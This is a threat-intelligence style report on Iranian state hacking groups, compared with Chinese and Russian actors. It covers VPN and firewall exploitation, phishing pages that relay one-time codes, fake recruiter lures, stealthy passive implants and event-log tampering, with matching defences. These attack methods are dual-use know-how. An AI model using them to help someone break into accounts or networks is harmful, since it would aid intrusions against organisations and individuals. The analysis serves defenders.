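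In 2020 Chinese hackers were exploiting much the same flaws. CISA issued alerts about the two countries on consecutive days that September, and Tenable's *US Cybersecurity Agency CISA Alert* shows that three of the four flaws in the alert on Iran were also in the one on China. One of those three, in Pulse Secure's VPN, had been public since April 2019, so hackers from both countries were evidently still finding unpatched devices well over a year later.

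The gap between Iran and China is much wider for their fastest groups. Three Chinese groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint in July 2025, weeks before the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Says Chinese APTs Exploited ToolShell Zero-Days Weeks Before Patch*. The attacks began as early as 7 July, 11 days before the attempts that led to the first public reports. *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (Zorz, 2026) describes another case, in which attackers used the flaw to hide their tracks. A fast Iranian group starts exploiting a flaw once demonstration code is public, by which time the best Chinese groups may already have been inside the most valuable victims' networks for weeks.

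### CyberAv3ngers and the FortiGate firewalls

Iranian interest in edge devices has recently spread to CyberAv3ngers, a group better known for attacking industrial equipment. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future found that between August and October 2026, operators using infrastructure linked to the group scanned or tried to exploit Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in Bahrain, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) describes the research.

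FortiGate firewalls often protect industrial networks, so CyberAv3ngers may be looking for a way to reach controllers whose owners have taken them off the open internet. That would be harder than the operations the group is known for. But IntelFusions doesn't identify the flaws involved or report that the group got through any of the firewalls, so the probing is evidence of what the group wants, but we can infer little from it about the group's skill.

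*FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* (Greig, 2026) reports that the two agencies said in October that FortiBleed, a campaign separate from that of CyberAv3ngers, had compromised more than 86,000 FortiGate devices with reused or leaked credentials. With so many weak devices available, CyberAv3ngers could plausibly have found some in six countries without unusual skill.

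Iran's attacks on exposed industrial controllers in 2026 show the same preference for unguarded targets. The Hacker News reports that the hackers mostly connected to the controllers through ordinary industrial protocols. By July, they had expanded from Rockwell Automation controllers to include those from Schneider Electric and Siemens, according to *Implications of Recent CISA Disclosures on Iranian OT System Targeting* (Slowik, 2026).

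### What fast patching prevents

If attackers begin exploiting a flaw seven days after the vendor releases a fix, as in the FortiSandbox case, an organisation that installs the fix after two days is protected five days before the first attack. One that takes 30 days is exposed for 23 days.

If we also assume that an exposed device has a 1% chance of a break-in on each day of attacks, the slower organisation's chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. With four such flaws a year, that chance rises to 60%, while the faster organisation's stays at zero. The table shows the results for a single flaw, including cases where attackers start earlier.

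| First attacks | Fix installed after 2 days | Fix installed after 30 days | Fix not installed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days after the fix | 0 days exposed, 0% | 23 days, 21% | 358 days, 97% |
| On the day of the fix | 2 days, 2% | 30 days, 26% | 365 days, 97% |
| 14 days before the fix (a zero-day) | 16 days, 15% | 44 days, 36% | 379 days, 98% |

The 1% figure is invented, and real attacks probably cluster in the days after demonstration code appears, but the comparison still shows how much the risk depends on when attackers start. An organisation that patches in two days faces little risk from a group that waits for other people's code, but a zero-day leaves it exposed for more than two weeks through no fault of its own. Kovacs (2026), in *Ivanti Zero-Day Chain Gave Attackers Root Access to Fully Patched VPN*, reported a case of this in October.

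The table also treats a device as safe once it is patched, which is true only if nobody has already broken in. CISA warned in 2024 that patching might not be enough for organisations Pioneer Kitten had entered while their devices were vulnerable. If the group breaks in on day 10 and the owner patches the device on day 30, the group's web shells and stolen passwords may still work on day 31.

### What is left to attack at a hardened target

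Iran's usual method would mostly fail at the main VPN gateway of an organisation that reliably patches within two days, because the attackers would arrive after the fix. Even if they arrived before it, a watchful security team would have a good chance of noticing many of Pioneer Kitten's next steps, such as switching off antivirus software and installing common remote-access programs.

An attacker with a valid login doesn't need to exploit a flaw. In the FortiBleed case, the FBI and Secret Service warned that victims would need to do more than patch their devices and reset passwords. Daily News Egypt's *Mideast infrastructure hit by advanced, 2-year cyber-espionage attack* reports that attackers used compromised VPN credentials to start an intrusion that lasted nearly two years at a Middle Eastern infrastructure operator. Phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key for every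 VPN login, would block most attempts to reuse a stolen password.

Forgotten devices are harder to deal with, because a company that says it patches in two days means only the devices its security team knows about. A test gateway that an engineer set up three years ago and never switched off belongs in the last column of the table, where a break-in is nearly certain, and attackers can find it on Shodan as easily as any other device. Large organisations that grow quickly probably have more of these devices than they think.

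An acquired company can bring in dozens of such devices at once, and the buyer may connect the two networks before anyone has checked them. Foreign subsidiaries pose a similar problem. In July 2026 Anomali reported that a group it calls Pulsar Kitten had targeted an American transportation company through its German subsidiary, and concluded that the group had deliberately chosen a weaker entry point. This is a single brief report, and it doesn't establish that the group exploited a known flaw, but the reasoning is sound because an attacker who can't get into the head office's network will try a branch that still runs its own firewall.

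The evidence for attacks through suppliers is somewhat better. *Iranian Advanced Persistent Threats* lists a mass exploitation campaign by MuddyWater in 2025 against N-able N-central, which IT providers use to manage their customers' computers. Breaking into one such provider can give attackers access to many customers. The attackers in the Cavern Manticore campaign moved from one Israeli IT provider to another in much this way. Pioneer Kitten has also used victims' cloud accounts to attack other organisations, which the FBI observed in the American academic and defence sectors. Traffic from a known university or contractor is less likely to look suspicious than traffic from an unfamiliar server.

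How useful a break-in at a supplier is to attackers depends on what the supplier can reach. If its staff can log in to the target's servers to maintain them, the attackers may be able to do the same. If the two companies share only invoices and a chat channel, the attackers gain no direct access, but they learn who talks to whom and about what, which helps them write a convincing phishing email.

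## Phishing and false identities

Iran's hackers are best known for tricking employees into handing over their logins, which works even at a company that patches every device within two days. Such a theft takes servers, purpose-built software and an operator who works quickly while the victim is still typing, as well as the false story that news reports concentrate on.

### Stealing a login, step by step

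Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) is one of the fullest public descriptions of the method. It covers a Charming Kitten campaign that began in mid-June 2025, during the Twelve-Day War, against cyber security and computer science experts at Israeli universities.

The attackers first research whom the target works with, what would interest the target and which messages the target is likely to answer. Outsiders see little of this research. In one MuddyWater campaign, however, the hackers wrote to both government addresses and private Yahoo and Gmail accounts, which the security company Group-IB took as a sign of careful research, according to The Record.

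The hackers then need a believable sender. The FBI's *Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting Personal Accounts to Support Operations* (2024), a joint advisory with other US and British agencies, lists identities that IRGC hackers have assumed, including relatives, well-known journalists seeking an interview, and email providers. Human Rights Watch (2022) describes a WhatsApp message from a supposed Lebanese think tank inviting one of its own staff to a conference. In June 2025 the attackers posed as fictitious employees of cybersecurity companies.

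The attackers then start a conversation with the target. *Uncharmed*, by Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues (2024) for Mandiant, found that Charming Kitten often corresponds with targets before asking for anything. Many of the documents it sends during this time are harmless and probably serve only to build trust, according to CyberScoop. The 2025 campaign moved faster, but its first messages never contained a link, so mail filters had nothing to catch. One message cited the war as a reason to meet urgently and proposed meeting in Tel Aviv, perhaps to make an online meeting seem easier.

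Before sending the link, the attackers asked for the target's email address. The fake Google login page then showed that address already filled in, as Google's own page often does. Some links led first to a page on Google Sites, a free web-hosting service, so the web address belonged to Google. That page was little more than a picture of a Google Meet invitation, and clicking the picture took the victim to the attackers' server.

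The fake page sends whatever the victim types straight to the attackers, who can enter it on the real Google site. If Google asks them for a text-message code, they make the fake page ask the victim for one. They have to work quickly because a one-time code soon expires. Check Point Research found 14 different screens in the software, including screens for text-message codes, emailed codes, authenticator apps and yes-or-no prompts on a phone. The page also records every keystroke, so the attackers get even a half-typed password if the victim closes the window.

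Once Google accepts the login, it gives the attackers' browser a session cookie, data that proves the browser has logged in. The attackers can then read the account without asking the victim for anything more. The FBI says typical signs of this access include an unfamiliar device connected to the account, rules that forward mail or hide security warnings, deleted messages, and attempts to break into other people's accounts.

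The same approach has got Charming Kitten into organisations' cloud systems, including Microsoft 365 email and files, though not always at the first attempt. According to a passage of Mandiant's report quoted by Anvilogic, a cloned website failed to capture the login code, and the attackers succeeded later by sending a prompt to the victim's phone.

Sources rarely give success rates. Human Rights Watch found that one campaign targeted two of its staff and at least 18 other people. Check Point Research mentions that Israeli journalists' accounts were compromised but doesn't say how many, and it shows one academic refusing to use a link because it asked for a password. In January 2026 the TechCrunch reporter Zack Whittaker analysed a phishing page aimed at Gmail and WhatsApp users across the Middle East. A bug in the page had exposed dozens of victims, including a Lebanese cabinet minister,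 but it isn't clear that Iran was responsible for the phishing.

A phishing campaign can work even with a low success rate per target. If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of being fooled, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is fooled is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Job offers and software installers

Malware on an employee's computer can give attackers everything the employee can open from it, whereas a stolen login opens one account. Iranian groups often pose as recruiters to get malware onto these computers. In 2025 Nimbus Manticore approached people in defence, telecoms and aviation, with a growing focus on Denmark, Sweden and Portugal, according to Check Point Research's *Nimbus Manticore Deploys New Malware Targeting Europe* (2025). It sent each person to a fake careers website with a personal username and password, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iranian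 Hacking Group Nimbus Manticore Expands European Targeting*. The personal login makes the site look more official and probably also keeps out security researchers. Job offers also help the attackers avoid detection, because few people tell their employer's security team that they have been looking for work elsewhere.

Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) describes three waves of attacks by the same group between February and April 2026. In February, targets in Saudi Arabia and Australia received career-themed archives, one posing as a job opportunity at the consultancy Accenture. The malware used a genuine Microsoft-signed program to start, then displayed a false error message so that the victim would think the file hadn't worked.

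The second wave came during the American military campaign that began on 28 February. The group now impersonated an American airline in its job offers and used a doctored Zoom installer, which Check Point Research thinks it sent with fake meeting invitations. The installer did install Zoom, but in the background it waited for Zoom to create its usual update task, then changed that task to run the malware instead. Many of the files in the hacking campaign carried valid digital signatures, which made them look like they came from a legitimate software company.

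In April the group switched from approaching people individually to using a fake download page for SQL Developer, a database tool. It registered dozens of other websites that linked to the page, which ranked high on Bing and DuckDuckGo for "sql developer". Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told The Hacker News (2026) that the group's ambitions had "extended well beyond targeted espionage in the Middle East". The American airline lures support that view, since the group usually matches its lures to the industry it is targeting. But Check Point Research names no American company that the group breached, so the campaign is better evidence of the group's effort and range than of its success.

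Software developers are particularly exposed to fake recruiters because running unfamiliar code is a normal part of applying for a programming job. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found an Iran-linked group offering jobs to developers in Egypt, Ethiopia and Afghanistan and asking them to complete a coding test containing malware (Antoniuk, 2026, *Iranian cyber spies target aviation, fintech developers with new malware*). One of the malicious programs could run on Windows, Linux and macOS.

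In November 2026 Check Point described a group that posed as a job applicant instead of a recruiter. It calls the group Volant Manticore and thinks it probably consists of former MuddyWater operators. The résumé of "Athena Marinou", supposedly a tourism professional in Cyprus, included a professional photograph of a woman who didn't exist, and its link to the full version led to malware. The likely target was a Cypriot airline that specialises in flights to Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian hackers target Israel-linked aviation, Saudi hospitals using AI*. Nothing shows that the attackers got into the airline. The lure was still a sensible choice, because recruiters have to open documents from strangers.

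The group used the AI-generated applicant in the Cypriot operation. When it turned to Saudi healthcare in September 2026, it sent invitations to a seminar on AI in healthcare, some from the hacked email account of a real private hospital (The Hacker News, *Iran-Aligned Volant Manticore Uses IPFS-Based KuboShell Backdoor in Espionage Campaigns*, 2026). A real account is probably more dangerous than an invented person, because it passes the technical checks on the sender's address and the recipient may already know its owner.

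### Which defences work

Passwords, one-time codes and phone prompts don't stop the relay, because a victim can type a code or approve a prompt without knowing that it will complete the attacker's login. CISA and FBI (2024) call codes sent by text message or email "not sufficient" against these IRGC hackers and recommend physical security keys or passkeys for every employee.

A security key holds a secret tied to a site's web address, and the secret never leaves the key. When someone logs in, the real site sends a random challenge, which the key signs with that secret. The browser checks the address, so on a fake site the key won't produce a signature that Google would accept. Even a victim who fully believes the attacker's story has nothing useful to give away. None of the 14 screens in Charming Kitten's software was for a security key.

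Keys do little against malware, which can act from a computer after its owner has logged in. An employer can reduce this risk by accepting logins only from managed devices, which are computers it has registered and controls, and by allowing only approved software to run on them. The table shows the usual result of each defence when it is set up properly.

| Attack | Codes and phone prompts | Security key or passkey | Managed devices only | Approved software only |
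|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login page with relay | Fail | Stops it | Usually stops it | No effect |
| Malware on a work computer | Fail | Fails once the user has logged in | Fails | Usually stops it |
| Malware on a personal computer | Fail | Protects the key, but not open sessions | Keeps it away from work systems | No effect |
| Help desk resets the login | Fail | Fails | Usually stops it | No effect |

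White Cloud Security's *When a "Zoom Installer" Is Not Zoom* (2026) argues that a strict list of approved software would have blocked the doctored Zoom installer. The company sells such a product, but its reasoning is sound as long as the list covers every component a program loads. A looser rule that trusts anything with a valid signature would be much less reliable, because many of Nimbus Manticore's files had one. Strict lists are hardest to enforce on developers and researchers, who install new tools every week.

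### Ways around strong authentication

A security key protects an account only as well as the weakest login method the account still accepts. If an employee with a key can also log in with a text-message code, an attacker running a relay will use the code instead.

Account recovery causes the same problem. Employees lose their security keys, so every company needs a way to let them back in. An attacker who can imitate a locked-out employee may persuade the help desk to register a new device. Criminals already do something similar by phoning employees. TechNadu's *Mandiant Reports ShinyHunters Extortion Tactics, Vishing, and SSO Compromise Target Cloud Environments* describes callers who collected passwords and login codes and then registered their own devices. One such login gave them access to several of the company's cloud services, and they stole data from these for extortion, according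 to ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns*. An Iranian group could copy this, though it would need someone who could improvise convincingly in English by phone. A help desk that checks identities by video or through the employee's manager would be considerably harder to fool.

Attackers can also steal a session after a secure login. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* reports that advanced attackers take session cookies to get past multi-factor authentication. Malware can copy the cookie from the victim's browser. Unless the service ties the cookie to one computer, the attackers can then use it elsewhere until it expires, so short sessions limit the damage.

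Personal accounts are probably the easiest way in, because an employer can't make its staff use security keys on their private email. Handala broke into even the FBI director's personal account. CISA and the FBI advise staff never to use personal accounts for business, but years of private mail are still likely to contain a few work documents and plenty of details about colleagues. An attacker can also use the real account to write to colleagues who trust its owner, which would be a good first step in targeting an AI company's staff.

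### How other states deceive people

Russian hackers have gone further in finding logins that strong authentication doesn't cover. One is the app password, a 16-character code that gives an older mail program access to a Google account without any further check. In May 2025 a sender posing as "Claudie S. Weber" of the US State Department wrote to Keir Giles, a British expert on Russian information operations, in an attempt to obtain such codes, according to BeyondMachines. Citizen Lab (2025), a University of Toronto group that investigates attacks on civil society, linked the operation to the Russian government.

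Device-code phishing, which Russian groups also use, exploits a login method meant for televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard. The attacker starts a login, receives a short code and persuades the victim to enter it on the provider's real website. Because the website is real, checking the web address and using a security key don't stop the attack. Administrators who know about device codes and app passwords can switch both off.

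The technical gap between Iranian and Russian phishing is clearest in the documents they use. In January 2026 the Iranian group Volant Manticore used a Word file, probably aimed at the Cypriot government, that showed a blurred page and a request to enable its content. The malware could run only if the reader opened the file and then agreed to the request. Trellix describes a campaign, using tools associated with the Russian group APT28, in which opening the attachment was enough because it exploited a software flaw. The hackers sent the messages from real government accounts they had compromised.

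Chinese hackers depend less on deception than Iranian hackers do, since they mostly get in through software flaws. In 2025, Talos often found Russian hackers getting in this way too. But Kahan (2026), in an article for the Israeli news site ynet, reports Google's finding that both Chinese and Iranian hackers use language models to create fake personas.

North Korea is the closest match for Iran. Its hackers pose as recruiters too, but thousands of North Korean IT workers have also used stolen identities and AI-generated profiles to get hired by large American companies. Employers give employees a managed computer and a valid login, so someone hired under a false identity gets past most of the defences in the table at once. The Iranian campaigns described here didn't attempt anything this ambitious.

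### Does deception make up for weaker technical skill?

The Daily Swig wrote that what Iranian attackers "lack in technical sophistication they make up for in social engineering trickery". Good evidence supports this when the victims are individuals. Justin Albrecht of the mobile security company Lookout told the site that Iranian phone malware relied heavily on open-source or leaked code and lacked many modern features, but worked, judging by the data it had taken from victims. Charming Kitten has read the mail of journalists and officials for years without needing a zero-day.

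The claim is weaker as a comparison with other attackers, because the relay is now widely available. NVISO's *Shedding Light on PoisonSeed’s Phishing Kit* (2025) describes criminal software, built with the same web technology as Charming Kitten's, that passes passwords and codes to the real service in much the same way. Group-IB linked another criminal kit with this ability to more than 100,000 phishing pages aimed at over 54 countries between December 2025 and May 2026. The Iranian groups stand out for the patience and research they put into each target, though the Russian approach to Giles was at least as careful.

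The attackers also make mistakes. In the June 2025 campaign, one email had "Sara Noviminski" as the sender and "Sarah Novominski" in the body, and some recipients noticed. But researchers hear mostly from people who recognized the deception, so the published examples probably make the attackers look clumsier than they are.

Fooling an employee gains an attacker little if the company requires security keys and managed devices, even if the attacker is more convincing when pretending to be a journalist or recruiter. Iranian groups would also have to get approved computers to run their malware, trick the help desk, or adopt something like device-code phishing. Device-code phishing should worry defenders most, because it takes little technical skill and suits people who are already good at keeping a conversation going.

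## Staying hidden: malware quality and operational security lapses

Attackers who get in with a stolen login or through an unpatched firewall still need time to find what they came for. At a hardened target they have to work under constant monitoring, possibly for weeks. Most Iranian groups use tools that a good security team should notice, but at least one, UNC1860, has malware that is much harder to find. Iranian hackers have also repeatedly exposed their own servers and files, and investigators have learned a great deal from these mistakes.

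### The usual tools

A backdoor is a program that lets attackers run commands on a victim's computer remotely. Firewalls block most incoming connections, so an ordinary backdoor connects out to the attackers' server at regular intervals to fetch commands. Defenders therefore watch outgoing traffic closely, especially repeated connections to an unfamiliar server.

MuddyWater tried several ways around this in a campaign that Group-IB calls Operation Olalampo, which began around 26 January 2026 and mainly hit the Middle East and North Africa. Victims opened an Office document and allowed its macros to run. In some cases the malware then installed AnyDesk, a genuine remote-support program that antivirus software usually doesn't block because many IT departments use it. MuddyWater's server also added random bytes to each victim's copy, so no two copies had the same digital fingerprint. That gets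 past a blocklist of known files, but not a company's ban on all remote-support programs except its own.

Other victims got CHAR, a backdoor that the hackers controlled by sending commands as chat messages to a Telegram bot. The malware repeatedly checks Telegram for waiting messages, runs the commands and posts the results in the chat. The victim's network shows only encrypted traffic to a popular messaging service. NVISO's *The Detection & Response Chronicles* (2025) explains that malware developers like this kind of polling because it is easy to write and doesn't require their own web server. They can also delete queued commands so that defenders can't read them later.

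The malware has to carry the bot's access token, which is a weakness because an analyst who extracts the token from a captured sample may be able to watch the bot. Group-IB monitored CHAR's bot and saw the commands the hackers ran, the tools they installed and how they collected data, along with traces of earlier use in late 2025.

Handala also uses Telegram. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Handala Hack Tied to HEAVYGRAM Telegram Backdoor That Can Steal Passwords* (2026) describes HEAVYGRAM, a Python backdoor that takes screenshots, switches on the microphone and copies browser, Telegram and WhatsApp data. A helper program first sets Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, to ignore the malware's folders. Group-IB traced HEAVYGRAM back to September 2023, and the FBI was still issuing alerts about it in September 2026. That is a long time for such simple malware to stay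 in use, but its targets were mostly dissidents and journalists, who seldom have a security team monitoring their laptops. At a company, a change to the antivirus settings should raise an alarm within minutes.

MuddyWater also uses other people's malware. eSentire's *MuddyWater APT + Tsundere Botnet* (2026) reports finding Tsundere, probably a Russian criminal product for hire, on an open server attributed to the group. Tsundere looks up the address of its control server in a smart contract, a small program stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Defenders can't easily take down the entry, and the attackers can change the address whenever they like. But the blockchain is public, so eSentire read two server addresses out of the transactions. Office computers at most companies also rarely query Ethereum, so the lookups can stand out.

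MuddyWater's own code is uneven in quality. One of its downloaders, GhostFetch, won't run on a computer that has less than 2 GB of memory or has ever had fewer than two USB devices connected, because analysts' test machines often fit that description. But after fetching the next piece of malware, GhostFetch starts itself again and again, for reasons Group-IB couldn't work out, and this burst of activity could alert the victim.

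However, MuddyWater is improving. In an earlier analysis, Group-IB found that since early 2025 MuddyWater had relied less on remote-support programs and more on its own backdoors. Fokker and Fernández Provecho saw the same change and interpreted it as a deliberate move toward better operational security. They also describe a Charming Kitten backdoor, TameCat, that runs almost entirely in memory and can receive commands through ordinary web traffic, Discord or Telegram, so blocking one channel doesn't stop the attackers from controlling it.

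### Simple tools as a choice

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, argues that Iranian groups use simple methods because of their advantages, not because they can't write malware. Its main example is Handala's 2026 attack, in which the hackers took over privileged accounts and sent the remote-wipe command built into the victim's device-management system. Unit 42 says the attack wiped over 200,000 devices, which matches Handala's own claim. Security software on the devices had no malware to detect, because the command came from a trusted system and an authorised account.

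This argument is convincing for wiping, since a Chinese or Russian team with the same administrator rights might well do the same. It is less convincing for espionage, where attackers want to stay for months. AnyDesk and Telegram are convenient for that, but a group with a quieter tool would presumably prefer it against a well-monitored victim.

### UNC1860's waiting implants

UNC1860 has quieter tools. *UNC1860 and the Temple of Oats* (Shulman, Mimran and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of passive implants, which are backdoors that sit on a server and wait for the attackers to contact them.

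TEMPLEDOOR, one of the clearest examples, uses a standard Windows component to listen for web requests at particular addresses on the victim's server. To contact it, the attackers' control program picks one of those addresses at random and sends a request that looks much like a visit to a website. TEMPLEDOOR can then run a command, transfer a file or pass traffic to another machine inside the network. To check that the implant is running, the control program requests one meaningless string and looks for another in the reply. Another implant, TOFUPIPE, waits on a named pipe, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data, according to the technical annex Mandiant (2024) published with the report.

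The request can come from anywhere, including a commercial VPN in the victim's own country, another organisation UNC1860 has broken into, or a different computer on the same network. Defenders therefore have no fixed attacker server to block. The traffic is also encrypted, so recording it doesn't reveal the commands.

| Method | Who opens the connection | What the network shows | What can give it away |
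|---|---|---|---|
| AnyDesk | The victim's computer | Traffic to a genuine support service | A program the company never approved |
| Telegram bot | The victim's computer, again and again | Encrypted traffic to Telegram | Regular contact with the bot service |
| Address stored on Ethereum | The victim's computer | A blockchain query, then an unfamiliar server | The query itself, and the public transactions |
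| Passive implant | The attackers | A few encrypted requests to a busy server | Unexpected software on the server itself |

Invented but realistic numbers illustrate the size of the difference. A backdoor that checks for commands once a minute makes 10,080 outgoing connections a week, all to the same place. A passive implant that receives ten commands a week makes no outgoing connections. If it sits on a web server that gets 100,000 requests a day, only one in 70,000 requests is malicious.

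Some of UNC1860's implants, including TOFUDRV and WINTAPIX, are also Windows drivers. They run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they can inspect or block what other programs do. Drivers are risky to write because a mistake can crash the whole machine, and a government server that keeps crashing will attract attention. TOFUDRV and a related implant, TOFULOAD, communicate through undocumented Windows commands, which security software is less likely to notice.

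UNC1860's most unusual trick was to reuse a driver from Sheed AV, an Iranian antivirus product, in its own malware, TEMPLEDROP. Antivirus programs often install a filter driver between the disk and other software to block attempts to change or delete their files, which stops malware from disabling them. In TEMPLEDROP, the driver protected the hackers' files instead. To make it guard files of their choosing, the hackers had to understand how the finished driver worked. Shulman and colleagues took this as evidence that the group can reverse-engineer Windows kernel components.

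They also describe TEMPLELOCK, a tool that stops the Windows service that records events and restarts it on demand. This leaves a gap in the log, so investigators can't use it to see what the hackers did while the service was stopped.

Most Iranian groups haven't shown these skills, but a hardened target could still detect UNC1860. Such a target usually copies its logs to a separate system as they are written, so a server that suddenly stops sending them is a warning. It may also keep a list of approved drivers, which would be very unlikely to include one from an Iranian antivirus product. UNC1860 also relied on known flaws, including one in SharePoint from 2019, to break into internet-facing servers opportunistically. That approach would rarely work against a company that patches within days.

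Supplying access to other groups also puts UNC1860 at risk of exposure. The group built graphical control programs, apparently so that people who had never seen the victim's network could operate its implants. Mandiant investigated several break-ins in 2019 and 2020 where both UNC1860 and OilRig had been inside the network, sometimes one first and sometimes the other. In March 2024 investigators also found UNC1860's tools alongside data-wiping attacks in Israel. When a team wipes computers, it reveals the access it was given, and investigators can then search for the same implants elsewhere. That search is a little easier because UNC1860 reused a component with the misspelled name "bsae64" in several of its tools.

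### How long they stay

There are few figures for how long victims take to detect Iranian hackers, and they vary widely. Cybersecurity Help's *Iran-linked Seedworm hackers breached Korean electronics maker in global spying campaign* (2026), summarising Symantec research, reports that MuddyWater was active at the manufacturer from 20 to 27 February 2026. The hackers used two genuine signed programs to load their malware, one of them part of the security product SentinelOne, and a public tool to steal browser passwords. Nobody knows how they got in, so they may have arrived earlier. They may also have left on their own, so the week of activity isn't necessarily the time it took to detect them.

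At the other extreme, Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe a Pioneer Kitten campaign against Middle Eastern energy and infrastructure that lasted about 21 months, from May 2023 to February 2025. The dates fit the nearly two-year intrusion at an infrastructure operator that began with stolen VPN credentials. When the victim cut off their first route in, the hackers switched to phishing and to flaws in time-management software. Fokker and Fernández Provecho call these flaws zero-days but don't name them, so this is at best another unconfirmed case of Iranian zero-day use.

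Shulman and colleagues do not say how long UNC1860's intrusions lasted. The espionage group that Anomali described had gone unexposed for six years, and victims of the Chinese BRICKSTORM campaign took over a year on average to notice it. The best Iranian intrusions can therefore last as long as good Chinese ones, at least against victims in the Middle East. But how long an intrusion lasts depends as much on the victim as on the attacker, and none of these Iranian figures comes from an organisation known to have strong monitoring.

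### The training videos

The best-known Iranian lapse came to light in May 2020. A basic misconfiguration had left a server that hosted Charming Kitten's websites open to outsiders. Wikoff and Emerson's *New research exposes Iranian threat group operations* describes how IBM's researchers watched someone upload more than 40 GB of files to the server over three days.

The files included screen recordings between two minutes and two hours long. Five of them seem to be training videos, each showing how to take over an account at an email provider such as Gmail or Yahoo. The operator logs in with a stolen password, exports the contacts, photos and stored files, and connects the account to Zimbra, a legitimate program that let the operator read new mail from all the victims in one place.

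Nearly five hours of video showed the hackers going through the accounts of a member of the US Navy and an officer in the Greek navy. They deleted the email providers' warnings about suspicious logins. Then they tried the victims' passwords on at least 75 websites, including banks, a pizza delivery service and a shop for baby products. Whenever a site asked for a second login factor, they moved on to the next. IBM found no sign that they had got into either victim's professional accounts.

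The videos also revealed details about the operators. One fake persona's profile had an Iranian phone number, and its inbox contained bounced messages to an Iranian-American philanthropist and two people who may have been State Department officials. IBM warned victims where it could.

A year later, Wikoff, Emerson and Gao reported in *ITG18* that Charming Kitten was still leaving stolen data on open servers, including about 120 GB from roughly 20 people aligned with Iran's reformist movement. Since 2018 IBM had found almost 2 terabytes of compressed stolen data this way. On one server it also found LittleLooter, a previously unattributed program for spying on Android phones. Because so much of the work was manual and the group needed training material for newcomers, IBM concluded that it employed many people.

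### The leaked office files

In 2025 outsiders obtained Charming Kitten's internal records. They included spreadsheets of website registrations, rented European servers and cryptocurrency payments, according to Fokker and Fernández Provecho. The files also showed that Charming Kitten shared servers and administration with Moses Staff, a supposed activist group that had attacked Israeli organisations. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence that a persona belongs to a state operation.

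It isn't clear how the files got out. If an insider or a rival hacker took them, the leak is little evidence of how careful the operators were. But they were plainly careless afterward. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* found that live servers and working passwords from the files remained accessible for weeks after the leak, when a competent team would have disabled them within hours.

### MuddyWater's open servers in 2026

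MuddyWater made similar mistakes in 2026. During Operation Olalampo, it left a folder of hacking tools on a control server where anyone could browse it. Group-IB also obtained the server's source code and a history of the commands the operators had typed. One entry was a string of Persian letters, which the analysts worked out was "tmux", the name of a common Linux program, typed with the keyboard still set to Persian.

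The group had hidden its servers' addresses behind Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic, but Group-IB found two of the real addresses through the servers' security certificates. It also found that one server had shown exactly the same web page as a MuddyWater server from October 2025. The operators had taken some precautions, though, and their malware shut itself down on computers belonging to a decoy healthcare company that researchers had set up to catch hackers.

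SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) summarises another investigation of exposed MuddyWater servers, published that March. Files on the servers revealed targets in Israel, Jordan, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and the United States, as well as several control systems the group had built.

OilRig made a subtler mistake by reusing an SSH key, a credential for administering servers remotely. Between November 2024 and April 2025, it set up websites posing as an Iraqi academic institution and fictitious British technology companies, and several of the servers had the same key. Researchers who recognise a key can search the internet for other servers that use it. In this case, according to Fokker and Fernández Provecho, they found the servers before OilRig had deployed any malware.

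At least one Iranian group is more careful. Check Point Research judged Nimbus Manticore's 2025 campaign to be the work of a mature, well-resourced group that prioritized stealth and operational security in both its malware and its servers.

### How Turla took over OilRig's operation

The most direct comparison between Iranian and Russian hackers comes from a case in which Turla, an espionage group that Western agencies believe works from Russia, hacked Iranian hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the NSA described the case in October 2019, in NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019). The advisory mostly refers to Iranian groups in general, but it cites Symantec and others who attribute one of the hacked control systems to the Iranian group OilRig. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) also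 cites Symantec in naming OilRig.

In late 2017 and early 2018 the NCSC warned about Neuron and Nautilus, two implants it had seen Turla use alongside its own malware, Snake. The implants were at first assumed to be Turla's too, but further analysis found them on many computers in the Middle East that didn't have Snake. On some of these, the implant had been installed from an IP address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers had connected to it later. The NCSC concluded that both tools were very likely Iranian, and that their makers almost certainly didn't know Turla was using them.

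Turla first tested the Iranian tools on victims it already controlled through Snake, then installed them on new ones. It also used its existing victims' networks to scan more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries for a web shell that the Iranians had left on servers. The web shell accepted only encrypted commands, so Turla needed the Iranians' keys to use it. Where Turla found a working shell, it used it to get in and then installed more tools. SC World reported that Turla had infiltrated organisations in more than 35 countries, but the advisory describes only scanning on that scale.

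Turla then targeted the servers the Iranians used to run their operations. It logged in to the control panels for Poison Frog, an OilRig backdoor, and ordered infected computers to download Turla's own tools. Symantec documented a victim in the Middle East that received Turla's malware this way. That victim's investigators could easily have mistaken the whole attack for an Iranian one.

Finally, Turla installed implants on the machines the Iranian hackers worked from. It copied files and keystroke logs, which gave it lists of current victims, the passwords to the group's servers and the code needed to build its own versions of Neuron. After that, it no longer depended on Iranian servers.

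In this case the Russians were far ahead of the Iranians. They monitored the Iranians' work as it happened, used their access to victims and left evidence that pointed to Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* later noted that some operations once attributed to OilRig might have been Turla's. No comparable Iranian takeover of a Russian group is publicly known.

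Turla is one of Russia's best groups, though, so its success doesn't show that an average Russian team could have done the same. Its scanning also showed that it didn't know where all the Iranian web shells were, and it made the mistake of leaving a log of the scan on a victim's computer, where investigators recovered it. Turla also considered the Iranian tools good enough to use.

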